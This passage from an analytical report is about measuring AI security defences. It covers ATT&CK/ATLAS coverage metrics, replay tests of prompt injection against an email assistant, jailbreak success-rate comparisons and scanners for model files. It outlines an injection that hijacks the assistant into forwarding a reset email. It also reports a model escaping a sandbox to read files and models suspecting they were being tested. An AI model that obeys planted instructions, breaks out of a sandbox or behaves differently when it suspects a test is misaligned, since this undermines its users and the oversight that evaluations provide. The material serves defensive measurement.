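| Coverage by high-severity rules only | 46% | No severity score | 26% |

Splunk had nearly twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques, so most of its additional rules must have been for techniques that already had a rule. Those additional rules may well have been worth writing, but a coverage percentage can't show whether they were.

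The lower half of the table uses scores that the vendors assign to their own rules. Severity is the damage an attack could do, and risk combines severity with confidence, the likelihood that an alert is a real attack. Analysts usually deal with high-scoring alerts first, so a low-risk rule may produce alerts that nobody opens. Counting only high-risk rules cuts the coverage of Splunk and Elastic roughly in half. Carbon Black has no risk score, and its high-severity rules alone still cover 46 percent, although the researchers' summary reads as if coverage halved for all three products. Splunk also still covers 46 percent when only high-confidence rules are counted. The size of the drop depends on which score is used, but a program should know how much of its coverage comes from alerts that its analysts ignore.

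No product had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these 53 to work out why, sometimes assigning more than one reason. For 21 techniques they found no effective method of detection, and for 14 of those MITRE warns that its suggested method works poorly. Thirteen techniques target infrastructure outside the monitored machines, and 8 take place on other people's platforms, as when an attacker reads a company's social media. A vendor could still write rules for most of these techniques and advertise the higher coverage, but many of the rules would fire constantly on harmless activity, which makes full coverage a bad target.

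Nine of the missing techniques depend on the customer's own applications. One of them, the theft of application access tokens, matters a great deal for AI because agents use these tokens to reach mailboxes and databases. A vendor can't easily write a rule for it without knowing which applications the customer runs and what normal use looks like, so that work falls to the customer's security team. The vendor may score well even if nobody has done it.

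### Disagreement over labels

A coverage map also relies on different people giving the same rule the same tag. Virkud and colleagues checked this by searching the rule descriptions for named threats, such as specific malware or a criminal group. They found 37 threats that appeared in at least two of the products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique tag. The products agreed fully on only one threat, and they agreed on 37 of 296 tags, or 12.5 percent.

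Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two vendors may have written rules for different parts of a criminal group's behavior. But the researchers also found nearly identical rules with different tags. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule that detects when someone runs nslookup, a Windows network tool, with certain options. The rules differed by only one option, but Elastic tagged its rule as a way to control a compromised machine, while Splunk tagged its rule as a way to steal data from one. Both tags are reasonable, because attackers use nslookup for both purposes.

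MITRE staff told the researchers that such diversity might even be a good thing. It may help an analyst understand an alert, but it is a serious problem when the map is used to measure coverage. A company that replaces Elastic with Splunk could see some cells turn green and others turn red while it detects much the same activity as before. Similarly, in an AI security program, one analyst may file the detection of the invoice that hijacks an email assistant under prompt injection, and another may file it under data theft through an agent's tools. The program needs written tagging rules, and it should have a second person tag a sample without seeing the first set of tags.

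Customers often take coverage figures to mean more than their makers intend. Staff at a firm that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that some of its customers took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure." In its guidance, MITRE warns against treating the techniques as a checklist to complete.

### Rules in working systems

A vendor's rule library shows what a customer could switch on, but companies seem to have much less running. The figures for this come from vendors that sell help with the problem. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports a CardinalOps study of more than 13,000 rules in hundreds of live SIEMs, which gather a company's logs in one place and run detection rules over them. The study found that the average company covers 21 percent of ATT&CK techniques and that 13 percent of its rules can never fire.

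The vendor Conifers examined 14,652 detections and concluded that 47 percent needed fixing, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*. It also found coverage gaps in one in three of the relevant ATT&CK techniques. "Needs fixing" can be defined broadly or narrowly, but a rule that can never fire is a more objective fault. Any team can look for such rules by checking whether its logs contain the fields each rule needs.

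An announcement by UltraViolet Cyber, another vendor, shows how quickly mapped coverage can rise. In a customer trial, its software found a way to raise coverage from 59 of 222 techniques (27 percent) to 136 (61 percent) by adding recommended detections (Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026)). The company says its engineers check every recommended rule against past data before deploying it, which is better than counting tags. It also says alerts did not increase. That would be excellent if the new rules are precise, but rules that rarely match anything would also add few alerts. Finding out which explanation is right requires carrying out the 77 newly covered techniques and checking which ones raise an alert.

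### MITRE's attempt at a better measure

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with member companies, responded to these problems in September 2026 with a new version of its Summiting the Pyramid project. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains the project's two main ideas, implementation coverage and detection quality.

An implementation is one way of carrying out a technique. In Feffer's example, an attacker creates a scheduled task in Windows to run a malicious program at a set time. The attacker could use PowerShell, edit the registry directly, run the command-line tool schtasks.exe or load a task definition from a file. If a technique has eight known implementations and the program's rules can observe two, implementation coverage is 2 out of 8, though an ordinary map would show the technique's cell as green. The team can use the other six implementations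 as a work list.

Detection quality has two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal that a rule depends on. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from ordinary activity. The two often conflict. A rule that matches the exact name of a malicious file will seldom raise a false alarm, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file. Matching every new scheduled task is hard to avoid but raises many false alarms, because administrators routinely create scheduled tasks.

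Robustness is the closest measure of defensive difficulty that any audit of rules provides. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) sets out five levels of robustness. The lowest is for values the attacker can change at will, and the highest is for behavior that no implementation of the technique can avoid. MITRE designed the levels for conventional computing, but they can be adapted to the email assistant. The last column gives hypothetical signals for it.

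| Level | What the signal depends on | Possible signal for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values the attacker can change at will | The outside address that receives the stolen mail |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings | Phrases typical of a published injection kit |
| 3 | A tool already in the environment | The way the assistant's mail tool forwards a message |
| 4 | Some implementations of the technique | White text on a white background |
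| 5 | The technique itself | The assistant obeys text that did not come from its user |

Level 5 is hard to reach for prompt injection because a language model keeps no record of whose words led it to act, whereas Windows can log the creation of each scheduled task. The team usually has to detect the consequence instead, such as a message to an address that no employee has ever supplied. An attacker who wants the assistant to send mail outside the company can't easily avoid that signal, but a rule based on it would miss an injection that only makes the assistant write a false summary.

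The robustness levels only rank rules. A rule at level 4 is harder to avoid than one at level 2, but nobody has shown that avoiding it takes an attacker twice as long, so an average robustness of 3.1 has no clear meaning. The share of critical techniques with at least one rule at level 4 or 5 is easier to interpret.

### The Detection Coverage Calculator

Scoring thousands of rules by hand would take too long, so the center built the Detection Coverage Calculator. It reads rules written in Sigma, an open format that works with many products. The tool extracts each rule's logic, works out which log fields the rule needs, and compares these with a catalog of implementations and the system activity each one requires. It then takes robustness and precision values for the fields from a scoring dictionary. It produces a spreadsheet showing which implementations the rules can observe and how good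 the signals are.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also tried its approach on 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs. Its *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK mappings alone don't reveal the depth or quality of coverage. This agrees with the Illinois study, although the center developed the replacement.

Even a perfect score from the calculator would not guarantee detection. The calculator analyzes the text of rules, so meeting the third standard of proof, an alert in a test, still requires running the test. The catalog contains only known implementations, so a score of 8 out of 8 overstates coverage if an attacker finds a ninth. The center used a language model to help build the catalog from ATT&CK's descriptions and Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack tests. That made the work feasible at scale, but an error in splitting or merging implementations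 changes the denominator for everyone who uses the catalog.

The main limitation for AI security is that the new mappings from log fields to behavior cover Windows Security events and Sysmon, a system-monitoring tool, but not prompts, retrieved documents or an agent's tool calls. A team could still apply the method by hand to its few most critical techniques. For prompt injection against the email assistant, it might list eight routes: the body of a message, an attachment, a calendar invitation, an image, a linked web page, a shared document, a reply from another tool and text the assistant saved earlier. If the rules inspect only message bodies and attachments, implementation coverage is again 2 out of 8. Because the list is a judgment, the team should date it and keep it with the result.

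### What ATLAS adds, and what leaves no trace

ATLAS covers the whole course of an attack, from gathering information about a victim's models to poisoning training data, injecting prompts and copying a model through its query interface. It also lists mitigations and case studies. UltraViolet's software already produces an ATLAS scorecard alongside the ATT&CK one, so security managers will probably see many more green cells for attack techniques that target AI.

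Some ATLAS techniques leave no trace that a defender could detect while the system runs. An attacker may train a substitute model and test attacks on it until one works. The victim's logs contain nothing until the attacker uses the finished attack, and even then they may show only one ordinary-looking query. Defenders also can't see an attacker download a public model or read the company's research papers. Poisoned training data does leave a trace, but it appears in the records of where the data came from, months before the model is deployed. These cases resemble the ATT&CK techniques that Virkud and colleagues found endpoint products can't observe.

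Full coverage is impossible if the list of techniques includes some that leave no run-time trace. Suppose 20 of the 80 techniques on a program's list are of this kind, and the program detects 36 of the other 60. Its coverage is 45 percent of the full list and 60 percent of the detectable techniques. Reporting both figures is reasonable if each exclusion has a written reason and names the control that deals with the technique instead, such as a check on the origin of training data. Without that requirement, a team can raise its score by calling any difficult technique undetectable.

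Cunningham (2026) describes the center's work on "ambiguous techniques", where the usual data can't show whether the intent is malicious. The center looked for the smallest set of logs that could support a good detection. Each log source had to contain what an analyst needs to tell an attack from normal use, and be accurate, timely and robust enough to justify the cost of collecting it.

Attacks on agents are often ambiguous in this sense. The email assistant forwards mail for employees as part of its job, so the team can't identify the attack from a log of the forwarded message alone. The team needs a record that connects the steps, including which document the assistant read before it acted, who asked for the summary and whether that person had ever mentioned the outside address. Virkud and colleagues found four ATT&CK techniques that products failed to cover because detection required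 following a chain of events, which rule-based products often can't do. Detecting attacks on agents requires following such a chain much more often.

### Agent attacks missing from the catalog

Until recently, ATLAS covered few attacks on AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project behind its expansion added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with agents and language models as a main area of growth. Attackers were using some of these techniques before MITRE listed them, so a program that covered the entire earlier catalog would have reported 100 percent coverage even though the newly listed attacks may already have worked against it.

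The same will be true of the present version, because attacks are cataloged only after someone has observed or demonstrated them. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception about ATT&CK is that it is a complete summary of attack techniques. It contains only behavior that others have repeatedly verified. Agents are newer than the computers and networks that ATT&CK describes, so more of their attack surface is probably uncataloged.

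ATLAS is likely to omit attacks that depend on a particular arrangement of agents, or to describe them only in general terms. For example, one agent may pass a planted instruction to another that has more permissions, or an instruction saved in an agent's memory may take effect weeks later in a different task. Even if the catalog has an entry for each step, it can't list every route through one company's tools. The team has to map those routes itself, starting from what each agent can read and do. The program also needs to detect accidents, such as an agent deleting a mailbox because it misunderstood a harmless request. ATLAS doesn't cover these because it catalogs the behavior of adversaries.

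Rule formats for agents are developing separately from the established ones. The Sigma project's page lists Agent Threat Rules, an open format for detecting threats to AI agents. A program that keeps its agent rules and general rules in different formats may need two attack-technique maps. An attack that steals a token from an agent and uses it on an ordinary server would then have to appear on both.

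### A denominator that grows

Adding techniques to the catalog makes it more useful, but it also makes the coverage percentage harder to interpret. If a program detects 40 techniques and its detections don't change, its coverage percentage falls as the catalog grows.

| Techniques in the catalog | Techniques detected | Coverage | Techniques not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 40 | 61% | 26 |
| 84 | 40 | 48% | 44 |
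| 101 | 40 | 40% | 61 |

The program's coverage has fallen by 21 percentage points, even though it hasn't switched off any rules. It would need about 21 more detections just to return to 61 percent.

If the 35 added techniques already worked against the company's systems, however, the company was exposed to them all along, and the original 61 percent overstated its coverage. Its defenses are as strong as they were before the figure fell, but the company knows more about what they miss. To separate changes in the defenses from changes in the list, the program can recalculate earlier figures on the new list.

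ATT&CK also changes, sometimes in structure. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the October 2025 release replaced the catalog's old detection advice with "detection strategies" and retired data sources as a category. WA Government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, a self-assessment from Western Australia, organizes part of its checklist by those data sources. An organization that uses it has to translate the checklist to the new structure or keep an old version of the catalog for reference. The baseline also asks service providers to report detection coverage every month. Because ATLAS has a monthly release schedule, a provider that reports on AI techniques could have to measure coverage against a different number of techniques each time.

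Mixing techniques and sub-techniques creates a similar problem. Virkud and colleagues left out sub-techniques because vendors seldom tagged rules with them in 2022, while MITRE's count of 45 additions includes both. If a program starts counting sub-techniques halfway through the year, both the numerator and the denominator of its coverage change, and coverage may rise or fall as a result.

### Tracking campaigns instead

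Howard thinks the whole exercise measures the wrong thing. In his view, defenders should first ask which attack campaigns are aimed at their organization. A campaign is a particular group's sequence of steps, from reconnaissance to theft or damage, and he estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 distinct campaigns are active on any given day. A coverage score of 45 percent could be good or bad, and he calls the percentage "mostly decorative" unless the reader knows the denominator, the quality of the controls and whether the techniques matter to the company.

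Howard would replace the grid of techniques with a table of campaigns. Each row would show how many controls the company has deployed against that campaign's known procedures, and how many of them fired in the past 30 days. In his mock-up, 20 controls linked to the criminal group DarkSide have fired and 75 have not, which he takes as a strong sign that DarkSide is in the network. A single alert linked to another group probably means something else.

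The argument is clearly right that attackers carry out procedures, not catalog entries, and that a defender who knows one group is behind 23 alerts will respond differently from one who sees 23 unrelated events. But the alerts are weaker evidence of a particular attacker than Howard's example suggests. Suppose DarkSide is in 1 of every 1,000 networks and produces at least 20 such alerts in 90 percent of the networks it is in. If ordinary administration and other attackers produce the same pattern in 2 percent of the networks without DarkSide, only about 4 percent of networks with the pattern contain DarkSide. Howard does ask how unique the signals are, and this result depends on the answer.

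His table is also more useful for finding a current attack than for judging the program. If nothing in a row fires, the group may have stayed away, or the controls may not work. The number of controls that fire, like the count of blocked prompts, can rise simply because there are more attacks. A campaign table is also harder to build for AI systems, because it needs detailed public reports of whole campaigns, and attacks on agents are too new for many such reports to exist.

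A compromise is to measure coverage against the attacks that matter most to the organization. Help Net Security's *Binary Defense expands NightBeacon with threat-aligned Detection Coverage Index* (2026) describes a commercial version that scores coverage separately for threats such as ransomware and data theft. The resulting "confidence score" is the vendor's own measure, and it changes when the threat profile changes as well as when detections improve. An AI security program can do the same more simply by listing the steps of three or four plausible attacks on its own systems. For the hijacked email assistant, the steps would be the planted instruction, the search for the reset message, the forwarding of that message and the attacker's login with the new password. Good detection at any one of these steps gives the program a chance to stop the attack, even if coverage elsewhere on the map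 is poor.

Howard concedes that coverage dashboards are useful, and their best use is to find blind spots. A red cell is often more informative than a green one, because the program almost certainly can't detect a technique that has no rule and no relevant data, whereas a green cell may rest on a rule that has never fired. The three products in the Illinois study had almost no coverage of the two earliest stages of an attack, and a map makes that gap easy to see. A team that saw a whole row of red cells for agents' tool use on an ATLAS map would learn that it isn't logging tool calls at all, which is a problem it can fix in weeks.

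A red cell needs a quick check before anyone builds a new detection, because inconsistent tagging may have put a working rule under a neighboring technique. Green cells need more checking. The team can carry out each technique to see whether an alert appears, starting with those that would do the most harm if undetected.

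## Controlled tests with known attacks

The most direct way to test defenses against a known attack is to carry it out. In a replay test, a team runs a set of known attacks against a copy of its system and records what the defenses do each time. Unlike a guardrail's log, this record includes the attacks that got through.

### Running a replay test

The team chooses attacks for each of its critical categories, for example 20 prompt injections against the email assistant. These should arrive by different routes, such as message bodies, attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents, and have different goals, because 20 rewordings of the white-text invoice would mostly test one attack. Before running the attacks, the team writes down what counts as success for the attacker (say, a message sent to an outside address) and what counts as a usable alert (say, one that identifies the hijacked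 message within an hour).

It then sets up a copy of the assistant with the same model version, standing instructions, tools, guardrails and logging as the live one, but with invented mail and passwords that don't work. AI developers test their models in a similar way and publish the results in documents called system cards. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes running 112 harmful computer tasks in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no internet connection. Isolation can fail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it is a good reason to keep working passwords off any machine that hosts the copy.

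The copy also has to look realistic. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 reasoned about being tested mostly in unusual or unrealistic settings. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behavior harder to predict. If an assistant behaves more cautiously because its mailbox holds only three messages, one of them an attack, the test will overstate its resistance. Surrounding each attack with a few hundred ordinary messages makes this less likely.

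The team runs each attack several times because outputs vary, and resets the copy between runs so that nothing the assistant saved carries over. Anthropic ran each prompt 10 times in its test of malicious coding requests. The team can count an attack as detected if, for example, at least 9 of its 10 runs raised a usable alert. Finally, the team sends ordinary traffic through the same copy and counts the false alarms.

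### Separate scores for prevention and detection

Each attack has two results: whether the defenses block it and whether they raise an alert. An attack that raises no usable alert counts as missed, even if the defenses block it. Suppose the 20 injections turn out as follows.

| | Usable alert | No usable alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack blocked | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Attack succeeded | 7 | 1 | 8 |
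| Total | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The defenses prevented 60 percent of the 20 attacks and detected 90 percent. A combined score that accepts either a block or an alert would be 95 percent, even though 8 attacks succeeded. An alert limits the harm only if somebody reads it in time, and in the earlier incident nobody did until four hours after the attack began. If the defenses block an attack without raising an alert, the attacker can keep trying without anyone knowing.

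The two scores can also move in opposite directions. If the team installs a filter that removes planted instructions before the assistant reads them, a rule that flags suspicious outgoing mail has nothing to detect in those attacks, so the detection rate falls even though the system is safer. The team can check whether the rule still works by repeating the attacks in the copy with the filter off.

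### False alarms on normal traffic

A rule that raises an alert on every message would detect all 20 attacks, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If the team sends 2,000 ordinary messages through the copy and 20 of them raise an alert, the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. At that rate, if the live assistant handles 50,000 messages a week, the rule will produce about 500 false alarms a week, twice the number of alerts that the analysts in the earlier example could get through.

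Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, will usually be much higher in such a test than in live use. The test produced 18 correct alerts and 20 false ones, a precision of 47 percent. In a week with 10 real attacks, the same rule would produce about 9 correct alerts and 500 false ones, a precision of less than 2 percent. Precision drops because it depends on how common attacks are. The false-alarm rate carries over to the live system if the test traffic is typical.

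For a guardrail or a model that refuses requests, refusing a harmless request is the equivalent of a false alarm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports both correct and wrongful refusals for Claude Haiku 5.5. The model refused 84.3 percent of malicious requests in coding tests, up from 66.6 percent for Haiku 4.5. In a separate test of general questions, it wrongly refused 0.82 percent of harmless ones, down from 3.05 percent. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

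A model can refuse more malicious requests without becoming less useful. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic compares results with and without two added instructions, one in the system prompt and one that reminds the model to check whether a file is malicious. With both instructions, Opus 4.5's refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 78 to 97 percent, and its success rate on permitted tasks rose from 93 to 97 percent.

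Paired scores also help interpret a drop in blocked prompts, which can mean either weaker defenses or fewer false alarms. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the missing blocks were false alarms. A customer could check this by sending both versions the same malicious and harmless requests.

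### Scanners that return no verdict

Scoring can also go wrong when the evaluator leaves out cases where a tool failed to answer. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for scanners that search AI model files for malicious code. Many such files use Pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when someone opens the file, so a company that downloads models from public sites needs to check them first.

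The eBay researchers built 170 test files and grouped them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of one file counted only once. They labeled 70 families as malicious and 65 as harmless, and left 10 damaged ones unlabeled. They ran three open-source scanners on all of them. F1, the usual summary score in such tests, combines precision with recall, the share of real attacks detected. The last two F1 scores in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

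| | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled families with a verdict | 67 of 135 | 135 of 135 | 110 of 135 |
| Malicious families detected | 22 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Harmless families wrongly flagged | 0 of 65 | 60 of 65 | 50 of 65 |
| F1, counting only verdicts given | 100% | 70% | 71% |

ModelScan has a perfect F1 because every verdict it returned was correct, but it returned none for half of the labeled families, including 48 malicious ones. If a missing verdict counts as a miss, it detected 31 percent of the malicious families. ModelAudit detected every malicious family but also flagged 92 percent of the harmless ones. Its F1 is barely higher than the 68 percent a scanner would get by flagging everything.

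How a company handles unscanned files matters as much as which scanner it chooses. If it allows every file that ModelScan doesn't flag, ModelScan stops 22 of the 70 malicious families. If it blocks every file that ModelScan doesn't declare clean, ModelScan stops all 70 and blocks 20 of the 65 harmless families, a much better result than ModelAudit's. Adding the other two scanners to ModelAudit and acting on a flag from any of them changed nothing, because ModelAudit had already flagged everything they did.

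These rates won't apply directly to a company's own files because Lan and colleagues constructed all the samples and used only Pickle-based formats. Many of the harmless samples also contained unusual constructs that a cautious policy might reasonably reject, so some of the "false" alarms reflect a stricter definition of danger. The scoring lesson still applies to any replay test. If a team detects 15 of 20 attacks and logging fails during 3 others, it should report 15 detections out of 20, with 3 unscored, rather than 15 out of 17.

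### How much 20 attacks can show

The team in the example detected 18 of 20 attacks, or 90 percent. The 20 are a sample of the many injections an attacker might use, and another 20 would probably have given a slightly different result. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples the Wilson interval is a good choice. With n attacks, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, it runs from

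(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root.

| Attacks detected | Detection rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 200 of 200 | 100% | 98% to 100% |

Suppose the team detects 20 of 20 in the next quarter. Its detection rate on these tests has risen from 90 to 100 percent, but the two intervals overlap widely. If the defenses hadn't changed and 2 of the 40 attacks were going to be missed anyway, both misses would fall in the first quarter about one time in four. The team therefore hasn't yet shown an improvement in its general detection rate. With 200 attacks per quarter, the same percentages would be convincing evidence of one.

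The result may still support a narrower claim. If the team missed two attacks because a log wasn't connected, and now detects both on every run after connecting it, the team has fixed those two weaknesses. The interval is about how well the defenses would do against similar attacks outside the set.

Repeating the same attacks does little to narrow that interval. Running 20 attacks 10 times each produces 200 results but still tests only 20 attacks, just as Lan and colleagues count five renamed copies of a malicious file as one family. The repeats show how reliably the defenses handle each attack. To learn about the wider category, the team needs more kinds of attack, and few programs will have 200 for a single category.

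Developers' own figures often rest on small samples too. In one computer-use test in the Opus 4.5 card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each target. The reported success rates are 0, 14.3, 28.6, 85.7 and 92.9 percent, all multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 targets. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was higher with extra safeguards (92.9 percent) than without them (85.7 percent), but with 14 targets that is a difference of one target. Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero with extended reasoning, but the upper end of the Wilson interval for 0 out of 14 is 22 percent. Anthropic notes that it highlights the best scores in these tables without taking the margin of error into account.

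A result of zero successful attacks is more informative when the test is larger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Wilson interval for the attack success rate runs from 0 to about 2.9 percent, if the scenarios are independent and resemble the attacks the model will face. The result is strong, but it can't show that the problem is solved.

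### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates are flawed because the two rates don't measure the same thing or don't measure it accurately. This problem is worse than a small sample, because more test runs would make the rates more precise without making the comparison valid.

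The Microsoft researchers set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Their example of a failure is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to be an accurate estimate of its quantity. This depends on suitable test attacks and a reliable judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded.

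The paper's main example of a failure of coherence comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. An earlier study tested its own method and an established one on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 respectively. For its own method, the study generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one and checked whether that one succeeded. For the established method, it checked a single response. If each response has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is about 98 percent. The gap between the two reported rates may come mostly from the number of tries.

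Chouldechova and colleagues tested this explanation on smaller problems of the same kind. They took 160 requests from another study and asked Llama 2 each one 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a very high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the requests, against a reported 88 percent for the best of that study's 17 jailbreaks. The judges differed slightly, so these two figures aren't strictly comparable either, but many of the jailbreaks had scored below 60 percent. Llama 2 is an old model and its rates are a poor guide to current ones, but with any model, more tries mean more chances for at least one to succeed.

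A test isn't valid if its requests are unsuitable. One of the same 160 "harmful" requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't break the providers' rules on any reasonable reading. A model that answers it raises the attack success rate without doing anything wrong. In a test of the email assistant, the equivalent would be a planted instruction to mark a message as read when the assistant is already allowed to do that.

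A judge can distort the comparison even when its overall accuracy stays the same. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes judged correctly × a) + (share of failures wrongly judged as successes × (1 − a)).

In the researchers' example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. Yet the expected measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The figures for the second system are consistent with a judge that recognizes 90 percent of successful attacks and counts 30 percent of failed attacks as successes.

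Judging errors matter more as defenses improve. Suppose a judge recognizes every successful attack but also counts 2 percent of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the measured rate falls only from about 3.0 percent to 2.5 percent, and most of that 2.5 percent is judging error. At such low rates, a person should review every apparent success.

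A security team comparing its own results across quarters can meet the two conditions more easily than researchers comparing published papers, because it controls the whole test. It has to keep several things fixed from one quarter to the next.

| Part of the test | Example of a change | Effect on the reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per goal | From 1 to 10 | Rises from 5% to 40% if attempts are independent |
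| Goals | Testers add requests the assistant may fulfill | Rises without any added harm |
| Success rule | A drafted message now counts, as well as a sent one | Rises |
| Judge | A new model grades the results | May rise or fall |
| Randomness setting | The copy is more random than the live system | Can rise at many attempts while the single-attempt rate stays flat |

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records. If the team saves every response, it can rescore last quarter's results with a new judge before comparing them with this quarter's. It also needs to replay the same attacks in both quarters and add new ones to show whether the defenses have merely adjusted to the old set.

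Anthropic's system cards show how misleading a comparison can be when the attacks may have changed. After no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the computer-use test, Anthropic wrote that it would develop stronger ones. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 78.6 percent after 200 attempts in a graphical interface, also with extended reasoning and without safeguards. If those were the stronger attacks, much of the increase reflects a harder test, and plotting the two numbers on one line would wrongly suggest that the model's resistance had fallen sharply.

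Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from these conditions when it only looks for examples of failure, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

### Success over several attempts

The number of attempts matters because an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5 percent, that chance is about 40 percent after 10 attempts and 99 percent after 100.

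Actual success rates rise more slowly. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks on AI agents that had worked against several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Reported | Predicted if all targets are equally hard | Predicted with two groups of targets |
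|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula predicts the result after 10 attempts fairly well but the result after 100 very badly, probably because the targets differ in difficulty. The last column assumes that each attempt has about a 7.5 percent chance of succeeding against 63 percent of the targets and no chance against the other 37 percent. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so further attempts go mostly to the hard ones. This model matches all three results, but that doesn't prove there are exactly two groups, because many other mixtures would fit as well. Attempts that resemble one another would have a similar effect, since an attack that failed once would tend to fail again.

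Unequal difficulty also affects estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs. A success rate of 4.7 percent suggests an average of about 21, but in the two-group model an attacker needs about 13 on average against an easy target and never succeeds against a hard one. A list of the attacks that got through is therefore more useful to the email assistant's defenders than the overall rate, because blocking a few easy routes could remove most of the risk.

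Other models show the same slowing. Bathgate, in *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, reports attack success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 of 12.6 percent after one attempt and 87.8 percent after 100, where the formula predicts nearly 100 percent. Anthropic's separate coding test of Opus 4.5 found much lower rates, 0.3 percent after one attempt and 10.0 percent after 200, even though the automated attacker could revise its attacks as it went.

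By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had moved to a new benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government institutes, and replaced the old one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Schneier (2026) quotes results for Claude and competing models after up to 15 attempts in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

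| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 if all targets are equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The drop from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5 is a fair comparison in terms of the attacks and the number of attempts. Opus 4.5's 4.7 percent and Opus 5's 0.2 percent come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared fairly. Anthropic also helped build the test on which its models do best, although the government institutes' involvement makes the results more credible than those of a purely internal test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

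A company can't assume such a figure applies to its own assistant, because results vary greatly with the route of attack and the safeguards around the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, which is how the invoice reaches the email assistant. VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03 to 2.09 percent. A company with weaker safeguards, or with tools the developer never tested, could do much worse with the same model.

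## Tests of how much effort an attacker needs

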